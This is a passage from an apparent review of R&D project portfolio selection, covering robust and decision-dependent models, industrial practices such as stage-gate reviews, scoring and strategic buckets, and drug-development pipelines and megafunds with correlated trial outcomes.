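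If a company has 100 candidate projects and five constraints, a model that allows partial funding gives a clear yes or no for at least 95 of the projects, and managers can settle the rest by judgment. This is less useful to a funder choosing among three clinical trials, each of which needs its full number of patients.

Some projects can be larger or smaller but need a minimum amount to be worth starting. Arratia Martínez and López Irarragorri, in *MILP for selecting portfolio of R&D projects in public organizations*, allow a planner to fund each project either all or nothing or at any level between a minimum and a maximum. If f is the funding, the second option needs only the condition

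minimum × x ≤ f ≤ maximum × x

so f is zero when x is 0 and within the permitted range when x is 1.

Beaujon and colleagues were also concerned that all measures of a project's value were uncertain and none was generally accepted. They found that even large changes in the values had little effect on the selection in their test problem, but warned that this might not be true of other problems. The three-project example supports the warning. At a budget of 10 without overlap, A's value would have to rise by more than half, from 13 to over 20, before A became the best choice. With an overlap of 8, A leads by only 13 to 12, so a small error in any of the estimates could reverse the decision.

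### When the planner knows only ranges

In 2007, Juuso Liesiö, Pekka Mild and Ahti Salo introduced robust portfolio modelling for planners who can't give exact figures. The planner scores projects on several criteria but may give a range for each score. The planner can also make partial statements about the criteria, for instance that scientific value matters at least as much as commercial value. As with the robust energy budgets, the method keeps every portfolio that no other portfolio dominates and sorts projects into core, borderline and exterior. It also gives each project a core index, the share of the surviving portfolios that include it.

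Suppose the planner has a budget of 10 and knows only that A is worth between 12 and 14, and that B and C are each worth between 9 and 11. B and C together are worth at least 18, which is more than A could be worth, so better estimates would not change the decision to choose them over A.

At a budget of 11, A with B is worth between 21 and 25, and B with C is worth between 18 and 22. A with B is always the better choice even though these ranges overlap, because both portfolios contain B and A is always worth more than C. The surviving portfolios are A with B and A with C. A is in both, so its core index is 1, while B and C are in one each and have an index of 0.5. The planner can approve A immediately and spend any remaining time comparing B with C.

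A second paper extended the method in 2008 to uncertain costs and to interactions between projects. Interactions can leave much more undecided. If an interaction reduces the joint value of B and C by 6 to 10, the pair is worth between 8 and 16. At a budget of 10, the planner can no longer choose between the pair and A. Even if the loss were known to be exactly 8, the pair would be worth between 10 and 14, which still overlaps with A's range.

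Later work applies similar ideas to other kinds of incomplete information. Liesiö and Salo (2012) allow for probabilities and a planner's attitude to risk that are only partly known. *The {0,1}-knapsack problem with qualitative levels* (2020) deals with items that the planner can grade only by qualitative level. *Robust project portfolio management and optimal budget* (Demel, 2010) combines vague estimates with "strategic buckets", which are separate budgets for different parts of a company's strategy. The model calculates what extra money would be worth in each bucket, so managers can see whether to move funds between them.

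### When funding a project reveals its value

Most models of decisions over time assume that information arrives regardless of what the planner does, as share prices do. In research, information is often decision-dependent, meaning that the planner has to fund a project to find out what it is worth. As a result, a project with a lower expected return can be the better one to try first.

Suppose a planner can use one technology in each of two periods. The established technology always gives 10. A new one has a 0.3 probability of working. It gives 25 every time if it works and nothing otherwise, so its expected return in a single period is 7.5. Using the established technology twice gives 20. Trying the new one first, and switching to the established one if it fails, gives an expected total of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22.

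If someone else were going to test the new technology during the first period, the planner should wait. The established technology would give 10 in the first period, and choosing the better technology in the second would give an expected 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.5, for a total of 24.5. A planner using a model that assumes the information will arrive anyway would therefore wait, but if nobody else runs the test, that planner learns nothing and gets only 20.

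The mean-variance model penalizes the new technology for its uncertain return, but here that uncertainty is the reason to try it. Testing it would be pointless if it always returned 7.5. Links between projects can add to the value of a test. Francetich and Gambardella, in *Managerial Spillovers in Project Selection*, distinguish projects that share resources from projects where news about one also provides information about another. In the second case, an early result from one project may help the planner decide whether to continue a whole group of projects.

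Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2019), in *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*, review models of this type for oil fields, clinical trials and research portfolios. Most let decisions affect when the planner learns something, but far fewer let them change the probabilities, as when research funding makes success more likely. Salo and colleagues propose a method that can include both effects if each uncertain event has a limited number of outcomes and each decision a limited number of options.

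The calculations are difficult because a complete plan must specify what to do after every possible combination of results, and must prescribe the same action in any two situations the planner can't tell apart. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Jin, Georghiou and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the task by preparing a small number of follow-up plans in advance. The planner decides which projects to complete, sees their returns, then carries out the best of the prepared plans.

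Jin and colleagues also plan for the worst case among all the probability distributions that fit what the planner knows, such as average returns. On simplified research portfolios, this improved results by up to 70% on average over a method that used only the range of possible returns. In the two-technology example, a planner who prepares for the worst will try the new technology only if they know both its average return and how widely its return could vary. If they know only that it returns between 0 and 25, they will never try it. Learning that the average is 7.5 doesn't change this, because in the worst case the technology returns exactly 7.5 every time.

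## How industrial firms choose their research projects

Few companies choose their research projects by integer programming. Most combine profit forecasts, scores, charts and fixed budgets for different kinds of work, and leave the final decision to managers. These methods rarely account for correlations between projects, though fixed budgets can diversify a portfolio without them.

### What the surveys found

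The best-known survey, *New product portfolio management* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1999), covered 205 US companies. The table gives figures from a later chapter by Cooper and Edgett, *Portfolio Management*.

| Method | Companies using it | Companies relying on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Financial measures, such as forecast profit | 77.3% | 40.4% |
| Strategic methods, such as fixed budgets by category | 64.8% | 26.6% |
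| Charts, such as risk against reward | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| Scoring models | 37.9% | 18.3% |
| Checklists | 17.5% | 2.7% |

Companies that relied mainly on financial methods did worst on six measures of portfolio performance. Scoring models seemed best at finding high-value projects, and companies that used strategic methods tended to have balanced portfolios that matched their strategy. Cooper and Edgett blame the data more than the financial methods, because companies often lack reliable figures when they have to choose projects. They also report that the best performers used 2.4 methods on average. But the shares in the table add up to about 2.4 methods per company, so the best performers can't have used many more than the rest.

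A survey like this shows which methods successful companies use, but not whether the methods made them successful. Suppose 70 of 100 well-managed companies use scoring, and 30 of 100 badly managed ones do. Suppose also that 60% of well-managed companies and 20% of badly managed ones have good portfolios, whatever method they use. Then 48% of the companies that use scoring have good portfolios, compared with 32% of the others, even though scoring has no effect.

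Some of the performance measures overlap with the methods. A company that sets its budgets by strategic category will naturally report that its spending matches its strategy. Cooper also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the chapter refers readers to a company, Stage-Gate International, for his project-selection model.

More recent figures suggest that companies are still dissatisfied. Cooper and Sommer (2023), in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*, cite a 2021 study in which members of the Innovation Research Interchange, an association of companies that do research, rated their ability to choose and fund the right projects at 4 out of 10. They also cite a 2021 report by the Project Management Institute, in which 71% to 85% of businesses judged projects by their schedule, budget, scope and quality of work. A project can do well on all of these and no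 longer be worth finishing. Neither result updates the shares in the table, which are more than 25 years old.

### Gates and scores

Many companies run development as a stage-gate process. A project goes through stages such as a business case, development and field trials, and before each major stage managers meet at a "gate" to decide whether to keep paying for it. In the version that Cooper and Edgett describe, the managers first judge the project by itself and stop it if it is too weak. If it passes, they compare it with the company's other projects and either fund it or put it on hold.

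Companies in slow-moving industries tend to make their main decisions at gate meetings and review the whole portfolio once or twice a year. In faster industries such as software, managers may reconsider every project each quarter. A gate meeting allows a closer look at one project, but it is hard to find money for a good project when nobody is discussing the other projects the money might come from.

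Managers often use a scoring model at these meetings. Cooper and Sommer's has five criteria: fit with the company's strategy, appeal to customers, use of existing strengths, technical feasibility, and reward compared with risk. Each manager scores the project independently, everyone sees the results, and those who gave very high or low scores explain why. Users told Cooper and Sommer that this discussion was more valuable than the total score. The totals can be hard to use because many projects end up near 60 out of 100. Cooper and Edgett therefore prefer to have managers rank the projects against each other on each criterion.

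Cooper and Sommer mention research in which scoring models predicted the outcomes of new products with up to 83% accuracy before development began. They also estimate that about 25% of projects at that stage eventually succeed. If the tested products failed at the same rate, predicting failure every time would have been about 75% accurate, so the models' advantage may be smaller than it sounds.

Their most detailed example is a simplified version of a real review at a company they call Clay Products. The company had six projects under way that needed $2.6 million a quarter, but its budget was only $1.5 million.

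| Project | Forecast value, $ million | Cost per quarter, $ million | Value divided by cost | Score out of 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-opaque sheet | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 78.1 | Fund |
| Mineral replacement | 2.8 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 82.5 | Fund |
| Plastic filler | 4.8 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 75.0 | Fund |
| Cosmetic grade | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 77.2 | Fund |
| Drilling fluid | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 69.1 | Hold |
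| Adsorbent | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 65.1 | Hold |

Managers ranked the projects by score and by value divided by cost, then worked down the combined list until the money ran out. The four projects they chose have a total forecast value of $14.1 million. Integer programming would choose the same four. A company that ranked projects by value alone would fund the drilling fluid first and have money left only for the super-opaque sheet, for a total forecast value of $11.5 million.

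One flaw in the example is that it divides each project's value by its cost for a single quarter. If the super-opaque sheet needed three more quarters and the drilling fluid only one, dividing by total remaining cost would give 3.8 for the sheet and 5.8 for the drilling fluid, reversing their order.

Clay Products had previously kept all six projects going with too little money. This delays every project, and money earned later is worth less. Cooper and Sommer report that pausing two projects and properly funding the other four was financially better.

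### Charts of risk against reward

A bubble diagram plots each project's chance of success against its reward, with a larger circle for a project that gets more money. Cooper and Edgett divide the chart into four parts:

| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to succeed | Pearls | Bread and butter |
| Unlikely to succeed | Oysters | White elephants |

In their example, a chemical business that wanted rapid growth put more than half its money into bread-and-butter projects, about a quarter into white elephants, and little into its three oysters. A bubble diagram makes such a pattern obvious without anyone choosing a value for risk aversion. Some businesses at 3M replaced the circles with ellipses, using width and height to show the uncertainty in the estimates. Bubble diagrams are also common in the drug industry, though managers still make the final decisions, as Ding, Dong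 and colleagues note in *Portfolio Management in New Drug Development* (2014).

Like RAND's chart of naval projects, a bubble diagram shows each project's own risk but not the causes of failure that projects share. Menke (2013), in *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective*, provides evidence that companies handle shared risks badly. He asked 44 organizations, 27 of them managing research portfolios, how often and how well they followed each of 50 recommended practices, then multiplied the two answers. Using decision gates had the highest average score, at 73%, and measuring and managing risks that affect many projects, such as the price of oil, had the lowest, at 36%. The organizations assessed themselves, and Menke, a consultant whose firm co-sponsored the study, warns against generalizing too broadly from the results.

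### How fixed budgets diversify without covariances

Many companies divide the research budget into categories, often called strategic buckets, before comparing individual projects. Managers decide how much each category should get, compare this with current spending, and rank projects only against others in the same category. Honeywell-AlliedSignal used three: research that might produce major breakthroughs, new products, and maintenance or improvement of existing ones. Categories can also follow markets, technologies or regions.

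The method protects long-term research from competition with small, safe projects whose profits are easier to forecast. It can also reduce risk. Suppose a company divides its budget equally among 12 projects with the same standard deviation, and projects in the same category have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the portfolio's standard deviation as a percentage of the figure for a single project that receives the whole budget.

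| Number of equal categories | Correlation of 0 between categories | Correlation of 0.25 between categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 54% | 65% |
| 3 | 46% | 61% |
| 4 | 41% | 60% |

The managers don't have to know these correlations. They only need to choose categories whose projects tend to fail for different reasons. If projects in different categories were as closely correlated as projects in the same category, the figure would stay at 74% however many categories there were. For instance, separate budgets for Europe and Asia give little protection against a technical failure if both regions are waiting for the same product.

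Fixed category budgets can also force a company to reject a better project than one it funds. If the best rejected project in one category has an expected return of 30 and the weakest funded project in another has 25, and both cost the same, the company gives up 5 in expected return to keep its division of the budget. Managers can compare that loss with their reasons for the division. An optimizer with a risk-aversion parameter also trades away expected return, but the loss is harder for managers to see.

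### SmithKline Beecham

The drug company SmithKline Beecham changed how it chose projects in the 1990s, a process Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described in the Harvard Business Review in 1998. R&D Today, the website of a research-management association, summarizes their article. Before the change, project leaders competed for money by promoting work that only they fully understood. According to an HSTalks lecture on the case, leaders could choose whichever analysis showed their project in the best light, then had to revise their proposals for each level of management. One manager remarked that dishonest people could manipulate the figures.

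The new process had three phases. First, each team had to prepare four proposals instead of one:

- continue as planned
- do more, or work faster, with a larger budget
- do less with a smaller budget
- close the project but keep as much as possible of what the team had learned.

Senior managers reviewed these alternatives before anyone valued them. According to HSTalks, this meant they could not later reject the results by asking for an option nobody had analysed.

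In the second phase, analysts collected the same types of information about every project, with help from people inside and outside the team. They used decision trees to calculate a high and a low value for each project, and the managers debated these values until everyone accepted them. In the third phase, an independent group inside the company assembled the portfolio it considered best and presented it to the managers, who could now discuss it without reopening the argument about the values of individual projects.

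An invented example shows how much the extra alternatives can add. The company has $8 million to spend, and each cell gives a proposal's cost and expected value in millions of dollars.

| Project | Close | Smaller | As planned | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2 | 2, 17 | 4, 20 | 6, 22 |
| B | 0, 2 | 2, 10 | 4, 24 | 6, 40 |
| C | 0, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 16 | 6, 20 |

If each team submits only its planned version and rejected projects are worth nothing, the best choice is A and B, worth $44 million. With all four alternatives, the company can fund the smaller version of A and the larger version of B and close C, which yields $59 million (17 + 40 + 2) for the same money. If A's leader objects that the cut loses $3 million, the managers can reply that the money adds $16 million to B. This comparison works only if both teams' estimates are credible.

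SmithKline Beecham projected a threefold improvement in return on assets, according to R&D Today. According to Menke, an effort that cost several million dollars increased the portfolio's expected value by $2.6 billion. The reported gain came from better alternatives and shared estimates, and did not require calculating a portfolio variance.

A project's expected value is a forecast. Menke stresses that it differs from realized value, which depends on what manufacturing and sales departments later do with the results. Choosing the version of a project with the highest estimate also introduces a bias called the optimizer's curse. With four equally good versions, the highest estimate will on average be 1.03 standard deviations too high. Open review can make the errors smaller, but it doesn't remove the bias.

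EVERSANA, a consultancy where one executive worked on the case, says the industry's main problem in the 1990s was having more projects than it could fund, while companies now spend more time looking for good ones. Dividing the budget better helps less when few projects are worth funding.

A similar approach worked outside the drug industry. Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner (2002), in *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001*, describe how the Gas Research Institute in the US estimated each project's expected benefits at several funding levels and used the ratio of benefits to costs to help divide its budget. The people who reported the case estimated the long-term benefits at tens of billions of dollars.

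### Why formal optimization is rare

Researchers and companies have favoured different methods. *The evolution of project portfolio selection methods* (Flechas Chaparro, de Vasconcelos Gomes and Tromboni de Souza Nascimento, 2019) reviewed 48 articles that proposed or improved a way of choosing projects. Fifteen used optimization or related methods for weighing several criteria, and only two were mainly financial. Yet financial methods were the most popular in Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt's survey. Flechas Chaparro and colleagues conclude that companies have adopted few of the many published models.

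Lack of data is one obstacle. A company's first sales forecast for a new product may be little more than a guess by its sales staff. Even Procter & Gamble, which Cooper and Sommer consider good at product development, found that its forecasts of project value averaged less than half the value achieved. If every forecast were too low by the same proportion, the ranking of projects would stay the same, though the company might reject some worthwhile ones. Errors that differ between projects are more harmful because they change which projects look best.

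The people who know most about a project often want it to continue, so they have a reason to exaggerate its value. If they inflate the forecast for a $10 million project by half, an optimizer will choose it over one accurately valued at $14 million. Using the same valuation methods for every project and bringing in independent analysts make exaggeration harder. Some companies also let project teams score their own work but hide those scores from managers until the managers have given theirs.

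Companies also have goals that are hard to express in one number. The portfolio with the highest forecast profit may consist mostly of small, safe projects for a single market, even when managers want to enter new markets or reduce pollution. A model can give each goal a weight, but managers have to agree on the weights. Cooper and Sommer say this is difficult without statistical evidence from past projects, so companies normally treat the criteria as about equally important and set a minimum score for some of them.

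Even a good recommendation has no effect if nobody is willing to stop a project. Pharmaceutical Executive describes drug companies that spread their staff over too many projects because they are unwilling to end any. Department heads then set the real priorities by deciding who works on what.

Past spending should not affect the decision to continue a project. If a project has cost $8 million, needs another $4 million and will be worth only $3 million, the company should stop it even if it is on schedule. But ignoring past spending also makes it hard to justify stopping a project that is nearly finished, because little of its cost remains. Suppose a project costs $5 million in total and will be worth $10 million when finished. At the start, the net gain is $1 per dollar still to be spent. When only $1 million remains to be spent, the net gain is $9 per dollar. If the project's value then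 falls to $4 million, the net gain is still $3 per dollar, three times as high as at the start. Companies therefore need to stop weak projects early, even though that is when they have the least information about them.

Formal analysis can disappear from a firm even when it seems profitable. Keefer and colleagues describe a study of 178 decision-analysis and related projects at Eastman Kodak between 1990 and 1999, which estimated that the work had added about $1 billion. By 2001, job cuts, transfers, promotions and retirements had reduced the group of analysts there to one person.

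### Using a model to question a plan

These obstacles are good reasons not to let a model make the final decision, but managers can still use one to test a plan they already favour. If managers at Clay Products insisted on funding the drilling fluid, a model would show that the best affordable portfolio containing it is worth $2.6 million less than the one they chose. They could then discuss whether the project has another benefit worth that much. Boeing's model was useful for the same reason. Flechas Chaparro and colleagues cite research suggesting that optimization is more useful when combined with scores, charts or managers' judgment.

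A model can also show which estimates matter. At Clay Products, the drilling fluid's forecast value would have to rise from $5.8 million to more than $8.4 million for the product to enter the best portfolio. If nobody thinks a value that high is plausible, a more precise forecast would not change the decision.

In Cooper and Sommer's examples, companies use AI to improve the estimates that go into a portfolio review, and managers still choose the projects. Lego uses machine learning to analyse public internet data, such as likes and clicks on popular videos, and predict which kinds of product will grow. Its product developers use the results to understand trends. Other companies use AI to forecast demand for new products. Cooper and Sommer cite research in which companies that used large datasets in product development had much higher success rates, but this comparison has the same weakness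 as the older surveys, because companies that can use large datasets well probably differ from the rest in other ways.

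## Drug development: company pipelines and pooled funds

Most companies have to guess their projects' chances of success, but drug companies can at least look up averages, because every new drug goes through a similar series of tests and commercial databases record the results. After laboratory and animal tests, phase 1 trials check a drug's safety in a small group of people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials try to confirm this in a much larger group. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. Much less is known about how far drugs tend to fail together, which matters greatly to investors who have tried to finance many drugs at once.

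### Success rates and how to count them

In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion calculated success rates from a database of more than 100,000 drugs, treating each drug-disease pair as one project. The table gives the percentage of projects that pass each stage.

| | Laboratory and animal tests | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 and approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
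| All drugs | 40.0 | 70.6 | 46.8 | 63.0 | 20.8 |
| Cancer | 44.1 | 63.8 | 29.4 | 44.8 | 8.4 |
| Infections | 30.9 | 71.9 | 60.5 | 74.1 | 32.2 |

Even measured rates depend on what the analyst counts. These figures treat a project as successful if it won approval in the United States, Japan or the European Union. If only U.S. approvals count, the chance of approval from phase 1 falls from 20.8% to 17.5%. The share is higher in the raw database, where 32% of records end in approval, because a successful drug gets a new record for each country and company that takes it up.

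A company pays for one stage at a time, so most failures cost much less than a success. Conter and Ion took average costs from an earlier survey, which put phase 1 at $25 million, phase 2 at $59 million and phase 3 at $255 million, a total of $339 million. But only 70.6% of projects reach phase 2 and 33% reach phase 3. The expected cost of a project entering phase 1 is therefore 25 + 0.706 × 59 + 0.33 × 255, or about $151 million. Dividing by the 20.8% chance of approval gives about $730 million in trial costs per approved drug.

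### Planning a company's pipeline

Many models of drug pipelines replace variance with the chance of losing money, which managers find easier to interpret. Blau and colleagues (2004) simulated a pipeline of drugs that affect one another's costs, sales and chances of success. They searched for plans with a high expected value and an acceptable chance of loss.

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a company with $100 million can fund either one project with a 20% chance of earning $800 million or four independent projects that cost $25 million each and each have a 40% chance of earning $90 million.

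| | One large project | Four small projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit, $ million | 60 | 44 |
| Chance of losing money | 80% | 48% |

A company that will accept at most a 50% chance of loss would choose the small projects and give up $16 million of expected profit. A weakness of this rule is that it treats a $10 million loss the same as a $100 million loss.

Variance penalizes unusually good results as much as bad ones, which matters for drugs because a few of them earn most of the money. Suppose project X always pays 10, while Y pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1. Y never pays less than X, and its expected return is higher, at 20. But its variance is 900, so a planner who maximizes E − λV prefers X whenever λ is above about 0.011.

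As a remedy, *Mean–Gini analysis in research and development portfolio selection* (Ringuest, Graves and Case, 2004) replaces the variance with the Gini coefficient, which in this setting is half the average difference between two independent outcomes of the same portfolio. Subtracting it from the expected return gives the average of the worse of two outcomes. For Y, two independent outcomes differ by 100 with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the Gini coefficient is 9 and the worse outcome averages 20 − 9 = 11. For X, the worse outcome averages 10. Y is better on both this average and the expected return, so the planner can discard X.

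The mean-Gini method is based on stochastic dominance, in which one portfolio dominates another if every risk-averse decision-maker would prefer it. A portfolio can dominate another only if it does at least as well on both mean-Gini numbers, so comparing these numbers is a quick way to screen many portfolios without choosing a value for risk aversion. Ringuest and colleagues tried the method on 30 candidate projects from an unnamed company. The method still requires a probability distribution for each project, and correlations between projects still affect a portfolio's Gini coefficient.

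Wiklund, Ytterstad and Miller (2025), in *Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry*, model how many new projects a company should start each year, and in which disease areas, to replace drugs that are losing patent protection. Their model uses no risk measures. It diversifies the portfolio by requiring a minimum number of projects in each phase and disease area, a constraint much like the fixed budgets that other companies use.

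The example has three disease areas. Drugs in area 1 are the most likely to reach the market, at 16%, but earn only $1.5 billion a year at their peak. Drugs in area 2 have an 8% chance and take the longest to develop, but earn $5 billion. Area 3 is between the two in both chance of reaching the market and peak revenue. The table shows the expected number of launches under four of the model's eight objectives.

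| Objective | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an average revenue target at the lowest total cost | 12.0 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Reach a revenue target every year with the smallest budget overrun | 13.7 | 7.5 | 25.7 |
| Stay within the total budget and earn the most revenue | 13.4 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Stay within the total budget and keep the worst revenue shortfall small | 24.7 | 13.3 | 18.7 |
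| Minimum required | 12 | 5 | 10 |

The last two objectives have the same budget limit and differ only in whether the company cares about total revenue or revenue in its worst year. That choice nearly halves the number of launches in area 2. In the first row, area 1 gets exactly the minimum the managers require, so that requirement, rather than the financial calculation, determines how much the company does there.

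Wiklund and colleagues acknowledge that using expected values is a simplification. If the projects succeed independently, a plan with 12 expected launches will miss the company's minimum of 12 more than 40% of the time. Correlation between projects would make large shortfalls more likely.

The right to stop a project after a bad result also weakens the effect of correlation on a portfolio's variance. Van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009), in *A Real Options Perspective On R&D Portfolio Diversification*, simulated two projects, each of which a company finishes only if its estimated value exceeds the remaining cost. If the company had to finish both, a correlation of −0.5 between their values would make the portfolio's variance 50% lower than for independent projects. With the right to stop, the variance is only about 10% lower, because a stopped project is worth zero however bad its prospects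 were, and its value can't fall further to offset the other's gain. A correlation of 0.5 raises the variance by about 30% instead of 50%. A planner who uses the correlation between the projects' underlying values in Markowitz's formula will therefore overestimate both the protection from negative correlation and the harm from positive correlation. The error shrinks for projects that the company is almost certain to finish.

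### A fund large enough to sell bonds

In 2012 Jose-Maria Fernandez, Roger Stein and Andrew Lo, financial economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed applying portfolio theory on a much larger scale. A "megafund" of $5 billion to $30 billion would buy interests in dozens or hundreds of experimental drugs. Pooling the drugs would make the fund's income predictable enough for it to borrow from pension funds and insurers, which rarely invest in single early-stage drugs. *Frequently Asked Questions About Megafunds* (Fernandez, Lo and Stein, 2015) compares the $157 billion that venture-capital firms had available in 2014 with a US bond market of $39 trillion.

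The fund would raise money by securitization, which means putting assets into a separate legal entity and selling investors claims on the income. It would pay senior bondholders first, then junior bondholders. Shareholders would get whatever is left, so they would take the first losses and receive all the extra profit if many drugs succeed.

The 2012 proposal starts with a simple example of 150 independent projects. Each costs $200 million and has a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $12.3 billion after ten years. A single project has a 95% chance of losing everything, so nobody would lend to it. But the chance that all 150 fail is only 0.05%. Two successes would be worth $24.6 billion, so the fund could promise bondholders that amount with only a 0.4% chance of failing to repay them in full. The proposal compares this with the record of the safest class of corporate bonds.

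This safety depends almost entirely on the projects being independent. By the equal-correlation formula, holding 150 independent projects cuts the standard deviation to 8% of a single project's, but only to 33% if each pair has a correlation of 0.1. The effect on the bonds is larger. The last column below assumes that a shared factor links the projects' outcomes, as in the venture-capital simulations.

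| Correlation between outcomes | Standard deviation, compared with one project | Approximate chance of not repaying the bonds in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% |

Another type of dependence would give somewhat different figures, but the pattern would be similar. Bondholders lose money only when nearly every project fails, and correlation makes that outcome more common. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a loss about eight times as likely.

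The main simulations were more realistic. They used the records of 733 cancer compounds, varied development costs at random, and allowed a fund to sell drugs before approval when it needed cash. One fund bought drugs at an early stage, and the other bought them as they entered phase 2.

| | Early-stage fund | Later-stage fund |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs bought | 100 before human trials, 100 in phase 1 | 100 in phase 2 |
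| Senior bonds, paying 5% a year | $1.25 billion | $6 billion |
| Junior bonds, paying 8% a year | $1.25 billion | $3 billion |
| Shares | $2.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Senior bonds repaid in full | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Junior bonds repaid in full | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Average annual return on shares | 8.9% | 11.4% |

Without borrowing, shareholders in either fund would have earned 7.2% a year. Borrowing raised the return partly by raising the risk. In the early-stage fund, shareholders' chance of losing money rose from 17% to 20%.

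These simulations gave every pair of drugs a correlation of 0.2 in market value, which is different from a correlation in whether they pass their trials. A fund whose drugs fall in price together gets less for each one it sells, while a fund whose drugs all fail their trials has nothing to sell.

Lo and Siah (2021) later studied correlated trial results in portfolios of drugs for rare diseases. The portfolios performed worse as the correlation rose, according to Conter and Ion. Lo and Siah found no study that measured the correlation, so they assumed 0.2 for every pair.

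Fernandez and colleagues also wonder whether there are enough good projects and researchers to absorb so much money, and whether investors could understand the risks. In their simulations, they chose drugs by stage of development alone, so skilled managers might do better. They also expect a large fund to be better at stopping weak projects than a small company with one or two drugs, which tends to carry on until its money runs out because everyone's job depends on those drugs.

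### Twenty-five treatments for one cancer

Correlation should matter more in a fund for a single disease. Chaudhuri, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer*, simulated a fund of 25 projects, each with a 12.6% chance of approval from phase 1. They asked doctors and scientists to rate how closely related the projects in each of the 300 pairs were, then converted the four possible ratings into correlations of 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.9. They used software to adjust these correlations to make them mathematically consistent.

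The table compares these judgments with simpler assumptions. The fund uses only private money, and a successful drug is worth $2.1 billion.

| Correlation between projects | Expected annual return | Chance of loss | Average total return in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every pair | 9.7% | 15.2% | −17.4% |
| Judged by doctors and scientists | 8.5% | 31.4% | −80.3% |
| 0.4 for every pair | 7.3% | 38.7% | −99.6% |
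| 0.8 for every pair | 3.8% | 63.4% | −100% |

All 25 projects fail in 17.0% of simulations that use the experts' correlations, compared with 3.4% if the projects were independent. The 25 correlated projects therefore give an investor about the same chance of at least one success as 13 independent ones.

The experts rated the relationships in words, and Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the number for each rating. Nobody has checked whether a "medium–high" relationship between two cancer treatments corresponds to 0.75. But the comparison shows that the choice matters, since moving from independence to the experts' ratings lowers expected return by only 1.2 percentage points but doubles the chance of loss.

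Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that private investors were unlikely to want this fund. They tested three ways to make it more attractive, again using the experts' correlations.

| Version of the fund | Expected annual return | Chance of loss | Average total return in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money only | 8.5% | 31.4% | −80.3% |
| With charitable grants | 10.1% | 28.8% | −78.8% |
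| With 40% of projects starting in phase 2 | 9.4% | 28.0% | −65.8% |
| With a government guarantee | 9.6% | 22.1% | −38.9% |

The guarantee protects investors best, but it shifts part of the loss to taxpayers and doesn't make any drug more likely to work. Buying projects in phase 2 reduces the risk of total failure from 17.0% to 11.9%, because those drugs have already passed a test.

### Drugs that share a biological target

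Conter and Ion replaced assumed correlations with historical outcomes. For each portfolio size from 1 to 100 projects, they drew 100,000 random portfolios from the database and counted the approvals in each. The database has no cost data, so they drew costs at random from survey figures. They measured a portfolio's return as its number of approvals divided by its trial costs, which avoids valuing each drug.

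| | 1 drug | 20 drugs | 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no approval | 79% | under 1% | close to 0 |
| Standard deviation of approvals per $ billion | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Average approvals per $ billion | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Moving from one drug to 20 cut the standard deviation by about 70%. It also nearly doubled the average return, which diversification normally leaves unchanged. Conter and Ion present this as a key finding about the benefits of scale, but they mention in a footnote that the figure is an average of ratios.

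Suppose one drug in five wins approval. A successful drug costs $500 million because it goes through every phase, while a failure costs $125 million. An investor with one drug has a 20% chance of getting one approval for $0.5 billion, or 2 approvals per billion dollars, and otherwise gets none. The average return is 0.4 approvals per billion. An investor with a very large portfolio spends an average of 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 125 = $200 million per drug and gets 0.2 approvals per drug, or 1 per billion. But 1,000 investors with one drug each would together spend the same amount and get the same number of approvals as one investor with 1,000 drugs. The single-drug average is lower because a failed drug's return is zero whatever it cost, so the money saved on failures doesn't raise the average.

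In this simulation, pooling therefore gives society no more drugs per dollar. Its benefit is lower risk, which might persuade investors to fund more research. The same arithmetic probably explains much of the fall in the ovarian-cancer fund's expected return at high correlations, since highly correlated projects behave more like a single project.

The random portfolios also can't be used to measure correlation, because drawing at random from a fixed list of outcomes makes the results independent, whatever caused the outcomes. If each drug has a 79% chance of failure, 20 independent drugs all fail 0.79²⁰ = 0.9% of the time, which matches the simulation. Portfolios of 100 independent drugs would also have almost the same standard deviation as the simulated portfolios of that size, although Conter and Ion argue that the standard deviation remaining at 100 drugs shows the effect of correlation.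 When they repeated the simulation for drugs that entered development in each year from 1998 to 2013, the variance in the number of approvals fell. The falling approval rate explains this, though they took it as a sign that correlations had weakened. For 20 independent drugs, the approval rates for 1998 and 2013 imply variances of 4.80 and 2.83, and the simulated values were 4.79 and 2.85.

Their evidence on biological targets is much more informative. A target is the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and if it has little to do with the disease, every drug aimed at it is likely to fail. Researchers have run 183 trials of 16 drugs that block one growth-factor receptor, and every trial failed. By contrast, at least nine antibodies aimed at the PD-1 pathway, which some cancers use to evade the immune system, have won US approval.

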